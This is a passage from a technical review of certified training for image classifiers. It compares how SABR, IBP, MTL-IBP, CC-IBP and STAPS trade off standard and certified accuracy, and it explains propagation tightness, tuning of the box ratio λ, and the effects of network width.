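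The ℓ1 penalty may also provide some of the regularization. In these configurations, its coefficient is highest on TinyImageNet, where the boxes are smallest, at between 6·10⁻⁶ and 1.2·10⁻⁵. It is lowest on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where it stays below 10⁻⁶. However, the three settings differ in many other ways.

The evidence is less clear for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues meant their search ranges to include all previously published values, but they capped λ at 0.5, and earlier SABR networks had used 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The configuration with the highest certified accuracy used λ = 0.5, so a larger λ might have done better. The optimizer could have reached a box radius of 5.6/255 by training with a larger ε, but the attack would then also have searched a larger ball. λ = 0.4 did better than 0.7 on De Palma and colleagues' held-out losses, which supports a smaller box if standard and certified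 accuracy matter equally, but not necessarily if the goal is the highest certified accuracy.

The box radius alone doesn't determine the result either. The middle and last configurations at 8/255 have almost the same radius, but the middle one has 58.1% standard and 31.6% certified accuracy, while the last has 54.9% and 35.0%. They also differ in training ε, attack and optimizer, among other things.

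A good ratio for one task may not suit another. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) applied SABR to variational autoencoders, networks that compress an input and reconstruct it. In preliminary tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ratio of 0.1 lowered the baseline error from 0.0062 to 0.0054 and the certified error from 0.0153 to 0.0151. Published ratios for classifiers at this radius are higher, between about 0.3 and 0.7.

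### Adapting the box to the image or the stage of training

Some images are much easier to certify than others. The verifier certified 4,311 CIFAR-10 test images for all six of Mao and colleagues' networks at 2/255, and 2,350 for none of them. A single λ may therefore be too strict for some images and too lenient for others. However, no published method appears to choose SABR's box size for each image, or to adjust λ in response to how training is going.

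The closest approach for individual images is ACERT, a variant of IBP training by Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*. For each image, it looks for the radius r at which the highest IBP bound on a score difference reaches zero:

$$\max_{i\neq t}\,u_i(x,r)=0$$

For each image, ACERT finds the largest radius r, up to a fixed maximum, at which IBP can prove that the network is robust. It then trains on the IBP loss at that radius and mixes in the ordinary loss. An image that the network misclassifies gets radius zero, and one that is already robust at the maximum gets the full radius. Finding r usually takes two to four iterations of a standard root-finding algorithm, which is little enough computation to do during training.

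On CIFAR-10, at 75% standard accuracy, the average certified radius was 18% of the maximum with ACERT and 9% with ordinary IBP training. These results don't show whether a separate radius for each image would help SABR, because ACERT centres its boxes on the clean image and Nurlanov and colleagues verified all networks with IBP. SABR's boxes surround attack points, and its networks need a stronger verifier.

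*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) had already changed λ during training. It trained a deeper network with SABR and two related losses, raising both the radius for the IBP bounds and the weight of the IBP component (λ for SABR) from zero to their targets over 25 epochs. Without this schedule, none of the three losses brought the IBP loss on validation images below 44, except in trivial networks such as those that always predict the same class. Even with the schedule, IBP could certify almost nothing. The schedule was fixed in advance, so it did not adapt to the network.

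### A tuning procedure

The evidence supports the following procedure, although no study has tested it as a whole.

1. Choose the verifier, its time limit and the desired balance between standard and certified accuracy before tuning, because the best λ depends on all of them. Set aside a fifth of the training images for tuning. On CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues obtained better results almost throughout when they tuned on the test images, a common practice that makes methods look better than they are.

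2. Keep the published training schedule and try values of λ spaced by a constant factor. At ε of 1/255 or 2/255, a sensible range is 0.001 to 0.1. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 0.3 on MNIST, it is about 0.3 to 0.8.

3. For each network, measure standard accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy on the held-out images. Use a complete verifier with a short time limit if possible. On CIFAR-10, cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left Kaulen and colleagues' best trade-offs essentially unchanged, while the total verification time for SABR at 2/255 fell from 1,585 to 227 hours. Incomplete verifiers are a less reliable guide. Among the best SABR networks, the rank correlation between CROWN's results and complete verification was 0.84 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 0.67 at 2/255, but only 0.39 on TinyImageNet. Each figure comes from 12 networks or fewer.

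4. Compare accuracy under attack with certified accuracy. If they are almost equal, lower λ, since easier verification has little left to gain. If the gap is large, raise λ or use a stronger verifier.

5. Next, vary the training ε, the attack radius and the ℓ1 coefficient, and readjust λ each time. A training ε that is 1.5 times as large also makes the box 1.5 times as wide unless λ falls. Where computing time allows, an automatic search over all settings is better. Kaulen and colleagues tested this with MTL-IBP, a related method that adds an adversarial loss and an IBP loss. At 8/255, their search matched the results of varying only the weight between the two losses in an expert-tuned setup, and at 2/255 it could beat them.

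6. Retrain the best few configurations with several random seeds, then verify them once on the test set with a long time limit. Certified accuracy for SABR on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had a standard deviation of 0.6 points over Mao and colleagues' three seeds, so a single run cannot separate values of λ whose results differ by less than about a point.

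## What did later analysis find about the regularization?

Müller and colleagues argued that a small box constrains a network less than a large one, but they had no direct measure of how strongly training had constrained a finished network. Three of SABR's four authors later helped develop one, called propagation tightness. Mao and colleagues define it in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* as the ratio of two widths, that of the output box IBP computes and that of the smallest box containing all of the network's outputs.

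### Measuring how loose the bounds are

For a two-layer linear network and a vector r of input radii, the tightness of each output is

$$T=\frac{|W_2W_1|\,r}{|W_2|\,|W_1|\,r}$$

where the division is separate for each output. T lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 the IBP bounds are exact. The network with layers (1, 1) and (2, −1), which computes 2x − x, has T = |2 − 1|/(2 + 1) = 1/3. If the second layer is (2, 1) instead, both paths from the input to the output have the same sign, nothing cancels, and T = 3/3 = 1.

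Multiplying a layer's weights by a constant scales the widths of both boxes by the same factor and leaves T unchanged. Tightness therefore differs from the output width that the robust loss penalizes, and a network's bounds can be narrow but loose or wide but tight.

Mao and colleagues prove that a network is robust on a ball exactly when the smallest box around its score differences lies entirely below zero. If T is 1 for all of these differences, IBP computes that box, so a single pass decides robustness as reliably as a complete verifier.

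With ReLUs, the smallest output box is usually too hard to compute. Mao and colleagues therefore use an extremely small input box, in which no ReLU switches on or off. The network is linear there, so they remove the units that are off and apply the formula to the rest. If both hidden units of the 2x − x network have ReLUs, T is still 1/3 for any positive x. For negative x, both units are off and the output is constant, so T is undefined.

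This local tightness approximates the tightness for larger boxes well as long as few ReLUs are unstable. Mao and colleagues compared it with exact values from mixed-integer linear programming on small three-layer convolutional networks. On MNIST, the average relative error was below about 0.5% up to the training radius of 0.05, and 2.2% at twice that radius. On CIFAR-10, it was below 0.3% for an adversarially trained network and about 1.2% for an IBP-trained one. The local measure slightly overestimates the IBP-trained network's tightness.

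### When is IBP exact?

IBP is exact for a two-layer linear network if, for each input and output, all the paths between them have the same sign. A path's sign is the sign of the product of its two weights. IBP adds up the absolute values of these products, and this equals the absolute value of their sum only if no two products have opposite signs.

The condition also links different inputs and outputs. For any two inputs and two outputs whose weights to and from the hidden units are all nonzero, each hidden unit lies on four paths, one for each pair of input and output. The product of the four path products contains each of the unit's four weights twice, so it is a square and therefore positive. If IBP is exact, each path product has the same sign as the network's overall effect of that input on that output. The product of the four overall effects is then also positive, so any three of their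 signs determine the fourth.

In a network with d inputs and d outputs, one row and one column of signs determine all the others, so only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free. For d = 10, that is 19 of 100. By the same argument, a two-layer linear classifier for CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs and nine score differences, would have 3,080 free signs out of 27,648.

As a result, exact networks cannot represent some simple combinations of features. For example, a network might compute both the sum and the difference of two pixels, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Three of the pixels' four effects on these outputs are positive and one is negative, so their product is negative and IBP cannot be exact for both outputs. If the hidden units are 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂, adding them and dividing by 3 gives x₁ + x₂, and subtracting the second from the first gives x₁ − x₂. For input radius 1, both outputs have a true radius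 of 2. IBP computes 2 for the sum but 6 for the difference, so their tightness is 1 and 1/3, respectively.

The result depends on the assumption that the weights are nonzero. If each hidden unit copies one of the two pixels, there is only one path between each input and each output, and IBP is exact for both the sum and the difference. But then the first layer computes nothing new, and it needs as many units as there are inputs.

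Mao and colleagues see the sign restriction as one reason IBP training reduces accuracy. The restriction need not rule out any function, since Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that ReLU networks certifiable by IBP can approximate every continuous function to any precision. It therefore limits what a network of a given size can represent. A trained network also doesn't have to be exactly at T = 1, and the theorem about the sign restriction does not quantify how much expressive power is lost at, say, T = 0.8.

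### Random networks and the effect of training

Before training, the bounds are very far from exact. Mao and colleagues consider a two-layer linear network with n hidden units whose weights are independent normal random numbers with mean zero. They divide the average width of the smallest box by the average width of the IBP box and obtain

$$T(n)=\frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\!\big(\tfrac{n+1}{2}\big)}{n\;\Gamma\!\big(\tfrac{n}{2}\big)}\;\approx\;\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}}$$

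Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The radius of the smallest box depends on a sum of n products with random signs, which mostly cancel, so it grows like √n. IBP adds the absolute values of the products, so its radius grows like n. With 500 hidden units and weights of variance 1, an input radius of 1 in one coordinate gives an average output radius of about 18 for the smallest box and 318 for IBP, so T is 0.056.

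Depth makes this much worse. For L layers, T is at most T(n) raised to the power of L/2 (with the exponent rounded down), where n is the smallest hidden width. A seven-layer linear network with at least 500 units in each hidden layer therefore starts with a tightness below 0.0002. Shi and colleagues' initialization stops the intervals from exploding, but it cannot change the tightness because T doesn't depend on the scale of the weights.

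In a two-layer ReLU network, about half of the hidden units are off at any given input. This has the same effect as halving n, so T is larger by a factor that approaches √2 as the network gets wider. Simulations gave factors of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one. For deeper convolutional ReLU networks, measured tightness also fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

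Mao and colleagues also prove that IBP training raises tightness, under strong assumptions. Let R(ε) be the average IBP loss at radius ε, so that R(0) is the ordinary loss. The theorem concerns the difference between them, which is the part of the loss that IBP adds:

$$\big\langle \nabla_\theta\big(R(\varepsilon)-R(0)\big),\;\nabla_\theta T\big\rangle\;\le\;0$$

The two gradients never point in similar directions, so a small gradient step that lowers the added loss does not lower T. Write A for the matrix |W_L⋯W₁|, which gives the true output radii, and B for |W_L|⋯|W₁|, which gives IBP's. In the revised text of 2026, the assumptions are:

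- The network is linear, its inputs lie between −1 and 1, and all entries of B are positive.
- Every pair of input and output has the same tightness T > 0, so that A = T·B, and this remains true when the weights change slightly.
- For each entry, the gradient of A divided by A is at most c times as long as the gradient of B divided by B. The constant c is below 1 and satisfies 2Mc(1 + c) ≤ 1 − c, where M is the largest row sum of A.

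Under the third assumption, changing the weights must change IBP's radii by a far larger proportion than it changes the true radii. M is at least as large as any score the network outputs, so c must be about 0.046 or less for a network with scores up to 10.

This assumption fails for the 2x − x network, where A is 1 and B is 3. Both gradients have length √7. Dividing these lengths by A and B gives √7 and √7/3, so c would have to be at least 3. The assumption also fails in every other two-layer linear network whose weights can all change independently. In these networks, a small change to any weight changes A and B by the same absolute amount, so the ratio of the relative gradients is 1/T, which is never below 1. With three or more layers the assumption can hold, because a weight's effects on the true radius along different paths may cancel.

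In this example, tightness rises because the loss rewards accuracy and narrow bounds together; narrow bounds alone would not be enough. A gradient step of size 0.1 that only narrows the IBP interval changes the layers from (1, 1) and (2, −1) to (0.8, 0.9) and (1.9, −0.9). The IBP radius falls from 3 to 2.33, but the true radius falls proportionally more, from 1 to 0.71, so T drops from 0.333 to 0.305. If the network must keep computing x, the true radius stays at 1, and any narrowing of the IBP interval raises T. Changing the original second-layer weights to 1.5 and −0.5, for example, raises T to 1/2.

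Mao and colleagues have since formalized all the paper's theorems and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but it doesn't show that real networks satisfy those assumptions. The main evidence that IBP training raises tightness in ReLU networks is experimental.

### Tightness follows the size of the small box

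Mao and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with IBP, SABR and adversarial training, with ε from 0.00001 to 0.05. Adversarial training barely changed the tightness of the bounds. With IBP and SABR, tightness rose with ε until the bounds were almost exact (T = 0.98). Networks with high tightness had much lower standard accuracy at every radius. They also had lower certified accuracy for ε up to 0.005, but higher certified accuracy from 0.01 upwards. The usual test radius of 2/255 (about 0.008) lies between these two ranges, and 8/255 is well inside the upper one.

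To separate the effect of the small box's size from that of the ball's size, the researchers trained SABR networks with three values of λ over a range of ε. The three curves of tightness against the box radius λε nearly coincided, so a small ball with a large λ gives about the same tightness as a large ball with a small λ when the box radius is equal. The curves also nearly coincided on MNIST, except for ε above 0.2, although smaller balls gave slightly higher tightness at the same box radius.

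This is the most direct support for Müller and colleagues' account of SABR. The attack still searches the whole ball, but how much training tightens the bounds depends mainly on the box that IBP propagates. SABR can therefore train against large perturbations while tightening the bounds less than IBP training at the same ε would.

In another experiment, they kept ε at 2/255 and varied λ for the standard seven-layer network. As λ fell from 1, tightness dropped sharply and both standard and certified accuracy rose, until tightness fell below 0.5 at λ = 0.4. Müller and colleagues' tuning and Kaulen and colleagues' search both yielded a much smaller λ for this setting, so a tightness of 0.5 is not a reliable target.

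### Five training methods at two radii

Mao and colleagues also compared SABR and IBP with methods that use intervals less or not at all. COLT combines attacks with DeepZ-type bounds and uses no IBP bounds. IBP-R, by De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, adds an interval-based penalty on unstable ReLUs to adversarial training. All five methods in the table use the same four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

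| Training | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | T, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | T, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 81.2% | – | 0.001 | 69.3% | – | 0.007 |
| COLT | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.009 | 51.7% | 26.7% | 0.057 |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.033 | 51.4% | 27.9% | 0.124 |
| SABR | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.182 | 48.2% | 31.2% | 0.950 |
| IBP | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.803 | 42.2% | 31.0% | 0.977 |

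At both radii, standard accuracy always falls as tightness rises. At 2/255, the two methods with very loose bounds certify the most images, and IBP certifies the fewest. But at 8/255, certified accuracy is about three to four percentage points higher for SABR and IBP than for COLT and IBP-R.

SABR's tightness at 2/255 is 0.182, less than a quarter of IBP's 0.803, but at 8/255 it is 0.950, close to IBP's 0.977. Box size can account for this. With Müller and colleagues' values of λ, SABR's box radius would be 0.2/255 in the first case and 5.6/255 in the second, while IBP's box is the entire ball, with a radius of 2/255 or 8/255. Tightness would then rise with box radius across all four cases, which fits the finding that tightness depends on box size.

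By this measure, SABR therefore avoids little of IBP's regularization at 8/255. Its certified accuracy is only 0.2 points higher than IBP's, which could easily be chance. But its standard accuracy is six points higher, a large gain for such a small difference in tightness. One reason may be that tightness values close to 1 make differences in the remaining looseness look small. IBP overstates the smallest output radius by about 5.3% for the SABR network, more than twice the 2.4% for the IBP network. The adversarial position of SABR's box, which tightness doesn't measure, may also help.

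Results from adversarial training suggest that high tightness at large radii is necessary for proving robustness but not for robustness itself. In their later benchmark, Mao and colleagues trained the seven-layer network at 8/255 with EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training. It had 79.0% standard accuracy, and strong attacks failed on 42.5% of the test images. The SABR network had 52.7% standard accuracy, and attacks failed on 36.1%. The EDAC network may be less robust than it looks, because attacks can miss adversarial examples and the verifier certified none of the ten images it was run on. But if the network is truly robust on most of the 42.5%, SABR gives up accuracy mainly to make robustness provable.

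### Wider networks

If IBP training reduces accuracy by limiting how units may combine their inputs, more units should help. Mao and colleagues illustrate this with data in a random k-dimensional subspace of a much larger space. A linear layer with k units can compress such data and a second layer can restore every point exactly, but a box passed through both layers comes out much larger. For large input dimensions, the average radius grows by a factor of about √(2k/π) for the smallest box that contains the outputs, and about 2k/π for the box that IBP computes. With k = 100, these factors are about 8 and 64. If the first layer has as many units as there are inputs, it can copy them, and the box keeps its size.

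Mao and colleagues used IBP to train networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with widths from half to 16 times the standard. They measured the share of training images that IBP certifies, which indicates how well a network can fit the data under this kind of training. The share rose steadily with width, though by smaller and smaller amounts, while tightness gradually fell. Extra depth helped only up to seven layers. In deeper networks, tightness rose and the share fell, although more depth should in principle allow a network to fit more.

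For the final comparison on test images, they widened the standard seven-layer network four times on MNIST and twice elsewhere.

| Setting | Widening | IBP, certified | SABR, certified | SABR, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 4× | 98.10% → 98.23% | 98.20% → 98.32% | 98.99% → 98.99% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 4× | 93.26% → 93.35% | 93.38% → 93.85% | 98.82% → 98.48% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2× | 55.85% → 56.18% | 62.84% → 63.28% | 79.24% → 79.89% |
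| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2× | 34.17% → 33.98% | 34.12% → 34.95% | 50.78% → 51.56% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2× | 19.46% → 19.92% | 21.21% → 21.36% | 28.63% → 28.97% |

Certified accuracy rose in all of these comparisons except IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It also rose for IBP-R on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, from 60.9% to 62.0%. The individual gains are small, so their consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single gain. For SABR, the gains on MNIST are at least four times the standard deviation between random seeds in the later benchmark, but those on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are at most twice the standard deviation.

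Width matters more for narrow networks. Mao and colleagues trained a fully connected network with six hidden layers on MNIST at ε = 0.1 using IBP. Widening each layer from 100 to 400 units raised certified accuracy from 67.7% to 79.9% and standard accuracy from 85.7% to 90.3%. Tightness fell only from 0.871 to 0.803.

The benefit of extra width may not carry over to other kinds of training. Mao and colleagues contrast their result with that of Wu and colleagues (2021), who found that extra width can make adversarially trained networks less stable under perturbations.

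Kaulen and colleagues retested the architectures in 2026 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, tuning the training settings separately for networks of different widths and depths. The wide seven-layer network gave very good trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy throughout. For SABR, though, the standard-width network produced more than half of the best trade-offs, particularly those with high certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and warn that their 300-second limit per image may have favoured smaller networks, which are easier to verify. Even so, better tuning appears to achieve much of what extra width does.

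### Does tightness explain the accuracy?

The comparison of the five methods shows that a network doesn't need tight IBP bounds to be certifiable at 2/255. The bounds for COLT's network are one twentieth as tight as those for SABR's, but its certified accuracy is three points higher. IBP-R's certified accuracy is four points higher than SABR's, with bounds less than a fifth as tight. These margins are uncertain because Mao and colleagues took the accuracies for COLT and IBP-R from earlier publications and trained the SABR and IBP networks themselves. A smaller λ might also have improved the SABR network, so the table doesn't establish that SABR is worse on this architecture.

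Very low tightness is not enough either. COLT has lower tightness than IBP-R at both radii and certifies fewer images. Adversarial training has the lowest tightness, and verifiers can prove almost nothing about the networks it produces. Mao and colleagues suggest that a slight increase in tightness over adversarial training may be useful, since COLT and IBP-R have about ten times its tightness or more, except for COLT at 8/255, which has eight times.

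The benchmark extends the comparison to more methods on the seven-layer network. At the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues found that methods with lower tightness always had higher certified accuracy, and the best networks had a tightness close to 0. This pattern is convincing on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracies range from 56.0% to 64.4% and averaging over three seeds doesn't change the order of the methods. It is less convincing on MNIST, where all six methods are within about 0.3 points of each other and averaging over seeds changes their order.

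Mao and colleagues found no clear relationship between tightness and certified accuracy at the larger radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, five of the six methods certify between 35.1% and 35.4% of the images, with standard deviations across seeds of up to 0.6 points, so any effect of tightness would be hard to detect. They conclude that reducing regularization helps at small radii but can lower certified accuracy at large ones.

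All of this evidence is correlational, because no experiment changes tightness alone. The methods differ in their losses, attacks and bounds. Even varying λ for SABR affects several things at once, including how far the box can move from the clean image and how many ReLUs training switches off.

Inactive units can raise tightness by themselves. If a bias turns off the second hidden unit in the 2x − x network, only one path remains and T rises from 1/3 to 1. High tightness might therefore be partly a symptom of inactive units, which could lower accuracy on their own. But inactive units are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Müller and colleagues' counts, SABR and adversarial training left almost the same share of ReLUs active at a single input, yet SABR's tightness in the table is 0.182 at the same radius, compared with 0.001 for adversarial training. This comparison is only approximate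 because the counts come from the larger seven-layer network.

Kaulen and colleagues did not measure tightness, but their 2026 results fit the account. At 2/255 their search chose smaller boxes, which should lower tightness, and both accuracies improved by more than a point. At 8/255 the chosen boxes remained large, and after equal tuning SABR, IBP and the other methods achieved broadly similar results. This similarity would be expected if training at this radius requires strong regularization, whichever method supplies it, but also if all these methods share some other limitation of IBP.

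## Does the box itself matter, or only the compromise between two losses?

A smaller box weakens the regularization of IBP training, but so would giving the IBP loss a small weight. De Palma and colleagues argue that SABR works because a single parameter moves its loss smoothly from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss and can be tuned to the best trade-off between them. If so, other losses with this property should do about as well, even without a small box.

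They call such losses expressive. A family of losses with a parameter α between 0 and 1 is expressive if:

- at α = 0 it equals the adversarial loss at the attack point
- at α = 1 it equals the IBP loss for the whole ball
- in between it rises continuously with α

The definition also requires the loss to stay between the two ends, but this already follows from the other conditions. SABR is expressive, with λ as α, because the box for a smaller λ lies inside the box for a larger one.

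To test the idea, De Palma and colleagues built the simplest expressive losses they could. Write aᵢ for the difference yᵢ − yₜ at the attack point and Uᵢ for its IBP upper bound over the whole ball. MTL-IBP (for multi-task learning) averages the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MTL}}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IBP}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$$

CC-IBP (for convex combinations) averages the score differences first and then computes the cross-entropy:

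$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CC}}=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq t}e^{(1-\alpha)a_i+\alpha U_i}\Big)$$

A third loss, Exp-IBP, averages the logarithms of the two losses.

### A small box or a small weight

SABR runs IBP once, on a small box near the attack point. MTL-IBP and CC-IBP evaluate the network at the attack point itself, run IBP on the whole ball, and give the IBP result a weight of α. For their main CIFAR-10 results, De Palma and colleagues used α = 0.004 for MTL-IBP and 0.01 for CC-IBP at ε = 2/255, and 0.5 for both at ε = 8/255.

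The same parameter value can mean different things in different losses. In the two-pixel example, where a is −0.7 and U is 1.0, the losses are:

| λ or α | SABR | Exp-IBP | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.31 |

De Palma and colleagues prove that the MTL-IBP loss is never below the CC-IBP or Exp-IBP loss for the same α. SABR's loss is the lowest in this example, but it need not be in others.

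In one important case, SABR and CC-IBP are the same loss. Suppose that no ReLU changes state within the ball, even according to IBP, and that the attack ends at a corner of the ball. SABR then centres its box at x' = (1 − λ)x* + λx. The network is linear on the ball, so the difference at x' is the same mixture of its values at x* and x. Write cᵢ for the difference at the clean image x and rᵢ for the IBP radius over the whole ball, so that Uᵢ = cᵢ + rᵢ. The small box has an output radius of λrᵢ, and SABR's upper bound is

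$$(1-\lambda)\,a_i+\lambda c_i+\lambda r_i=(1-\lambda)\,a_i+\lambda U_i$$

This is exactly what CC-IBP puts into the cross-entropy when α = λ. The box can therefore make a difference relative to CC-IBP only if some ReLUs are unstable or the attack ends away from a corner. Few ReLUs were unstable in Müller and colleagues' SABR network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, so the two losses should be similar there but not identical.

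### How the gradients differ

Two losses with the same value, or with the same two ends, can still push the weights in different directions. With two classes, let s(v) = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ), which is the slope of the cross-entropy when the score difference is v, and let u be SABR's upper bound on the small box. The gradients with respect to the weights are

$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SABR}}&=s(u)\,\nabla u\\
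\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CC}}&=s\big((1-\alpha)a+\alpha U\big)\,\big[(1-\alpha)\nabla a+\alpha\nabla U\big]\\
\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MTL}}&=(1-\alpha)\,s(a)\,\nabla a+\alpha\,s(U)\,\nabla U
\end{aligned}$$

MTL-IBP can provide a gradient on parts of the ball that SABR's small box leaves out. In the one-dimensional example, when the attack ended at the lower peak, SABR had no gradient on the higher one for box radii up to 0.75. The IBP bound over the whole ball, which is 2, does depend on the height of the missed peak. With MTL-IBP, the derivative with respect to that peak's coefficient is 0.44α, which is small but positive at every step, wherever the attack ends. However, whole-ball bounds also penalize looseness unrelated to any real peak.

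The other difference concerns images that the network already classifies safely. Suppose the attack reaches only a = −6, the IBP bound is U = 5, and α is 0.01. With MTL-IBP, the weight on ∇U is 0.0099 and the weight on ∇a is 0.0024, so the IBP term has four times the weight of the adversarial term even though its coefficient is only 0.01. With CC-IBP, the ratio of the IBP weight to the adversarial weight stays at 1 to 99, and both weights are small because the mixed difference is still −5.89. SABR behaves like CC-IBP here, because its whole gradient shrinks once the network classifies the small box with a wide margin. De Palma and colleagues make the same comparison between their two losses and conclude that MTL-IBP generally favours verifiability more.

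### The losses compared under equal tuning

De Palma and colleagues directly compared SABR with two related losses, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, building on their CIFAR-10 study of how closely each one approximates the worst-case loss. They used the held-out results to pick two coefficients for each loss, then retrained on all the training images and evaluated on the test set. One coefficient minimized the sum of the standard loss and the branch-and-bound loss, and the other brought the training loss closest, on average, to the branch-and-bound loss.

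| ε | Loss | Lowest summed loss: λ or α | Standard | Certified | Closest match: λ or α | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | SABR | 0.01 | 79.69% | 63.33% | 0.003 | 81.48% | 60.01% |
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.01 | 79.95% | 63.70% | 0.003 | 81.93% | 61.12% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.007 | 79.26% | 63.33% | 0.003 | 79.86% | 62.43% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 0.4 | 57.23% | 33.47% | 0.7 | 51.95% | 35.01% |
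| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 0.5 | 53.62% | 35.11% | 0.7 | 51.45% | 35.29% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.3 | 57.15% | 33.84% | 0.3 | 57.15% | 33.84% |

With the first choice, the certified accuracies at 2/255 are within 0.4 points of each other. These differences are too small to rank the losses, since Kaulen and colleagues measured standard deviations of up to 0.5 points between random seeds. At 8/255, SABR and MTL-IBP have almost the same standard and certified accuracy, while CC-IBP has lower standard and higher certified accuracy.

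The results on larger datasets are similar. On TinyImageNet, De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR themselves and chose the same settings as for CC-IBP, including λ = α = 0.01. SABR reached 38.68% standard and 25.85% certified accuracy, compared with 38.61% and 26.39% for CC-IBP and 37.56% and 26.09% for MTL-IBP. Müller and colleagues had reported only 28.85% and 20.46% for SABR, with λ = 0.4 and an ℓ1 penalty one fiftieth as large. Given the calculation for linear networks, we would expect SABR and CC-IBP to do well with the same settings, especially as the one-step attack used here takes steps large enough to reach a corner of the ball.

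On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, SABR reached 20.33% standard accuracy and 12.39% certified accuracy, slightly more than CC-IBP (19.62% and 11.87%) and MTL-IBP (20.15% and 12.13%). Exp-IBP did better, with 22.73% and 13.30%, but De Palma and colleagues had searched only coefficients of at least 0.05 to save verification time. They note that this favours Exp-IBP, because its loss is lower for the same coefficient.

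Still, expressive losses don't all train equally well. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Exp-IBP was extremely sensitive to α, and its certified accuracy was 61.65%, about two points below CC-IBP's. The training procedure can matter more than the loss. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* had included a baseline with the MTL-IBP formula and α = 0.5, trained in stages, one part of the network after another. At 8/255, IBP certified 26.2% of the test images for that baseline and 34.6% for De Palma and colleagues' network with the same formula and α. De Palma and colleagues attribute the difference to the staged training and to their own use of Shi and colleagues' initialization and warm-up penalties.

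### Does a closer estimate of the worst case help?

Müller and colleagues expected more accurate estimates of the worst-case loss to produce better networks, as did Mao and colleagues in the TAPS paper. In the table above, the closest match never gave a higher sum of standard and certified accuracy than the other choice. For SABR, the sum was 1.5 points lower at 2/255 and 3.7 points lower at 8/255.

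The test is less decisive than it looks from these sums. The first choice took standard loss into account and the second did not, so the comparison was biased towards the first. At 8/255, the closest match gave SABR 1.5 points more certified accuracy but 5.3 points less standard accuracy, which some users would accept. For MTL-IBP at 8/255, both criteria gave 0.3, the smallest value tried, so that row doesn't help compare them. The results at 2/255 are clearer, because the closest match lowered certified accuracy for all three losses.

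An ablation in the TAPS paper supports the same conclusion. TAPS runs IBP through the first layers and an attack through the rest, which gives a much closer estimate of the worst case than SABR does. Mao and colleagues don't train on this estimate alone, but multiply it by the ordinary IBP loss, so that an image contributes little if either factor is small. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the product gave 93.62% certified accuracy. When they trained on the TAPS loss alone, the network withstood attacks on 94.5% of the images, but the verifier certified only 17.5% and took an average of 817 seconds per image, compared with 6.9 for the product. (They verified only as many images as two days allowed.) Training on the close estimate alone apparently made the network robust but hard to verify. Training can lower a loose IBP bound by narrowing the intervals, which makes the network easier to verify, but an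 accurate worst-case loss doesn't reward this.

### What STAPS changes

STAPS, from the same paper, keeps SABR's small box but replaces IBP in the last layers with a second attack. This attack runs separately for each wrong class, within the intervals that IBP computes for the input to those layers. The score differences it finds replace the IBP bounds in the cross-entropy. Mao and colleagues multiply the resulting loss by the ordinary SABR loss.

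Training the first part of the network requires a gradient through the second attack. Its result ẑᵢ for unit i depends on the ends lᵢ and hᵢ of that unit's interval, but this dependence has no useful derivative. Mao and colleagues define one by hand, which they call a gradient connector. For the lower end it is

$$\frac{\partial \hat z_i}{\partial l_i}=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{2(\hat z_i-l_i)}{h_i-l_i}\Big)$$

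If the attack ends at the lower end of the interval, that end receives the full gradient. If the attack ends a quarter of the way up, the lower end receives half the gradient, and from the middle onwards it receives none. The upper end works the same way in reverse. Both parts of the network can therefore train together, which COLT's earlier combination of bounds and attacks did not allow.

STAPS can weaken the regularization without changing the box size. In their study of IBP training, Mao and colleagues varied the number of ReLU layers in the attacked part of the network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. With no ReLU layers in that part, STAPS reduces to SABR. With more, tightness fell and both accuracies rose. Lowering λ had the same effects, but they were larger.

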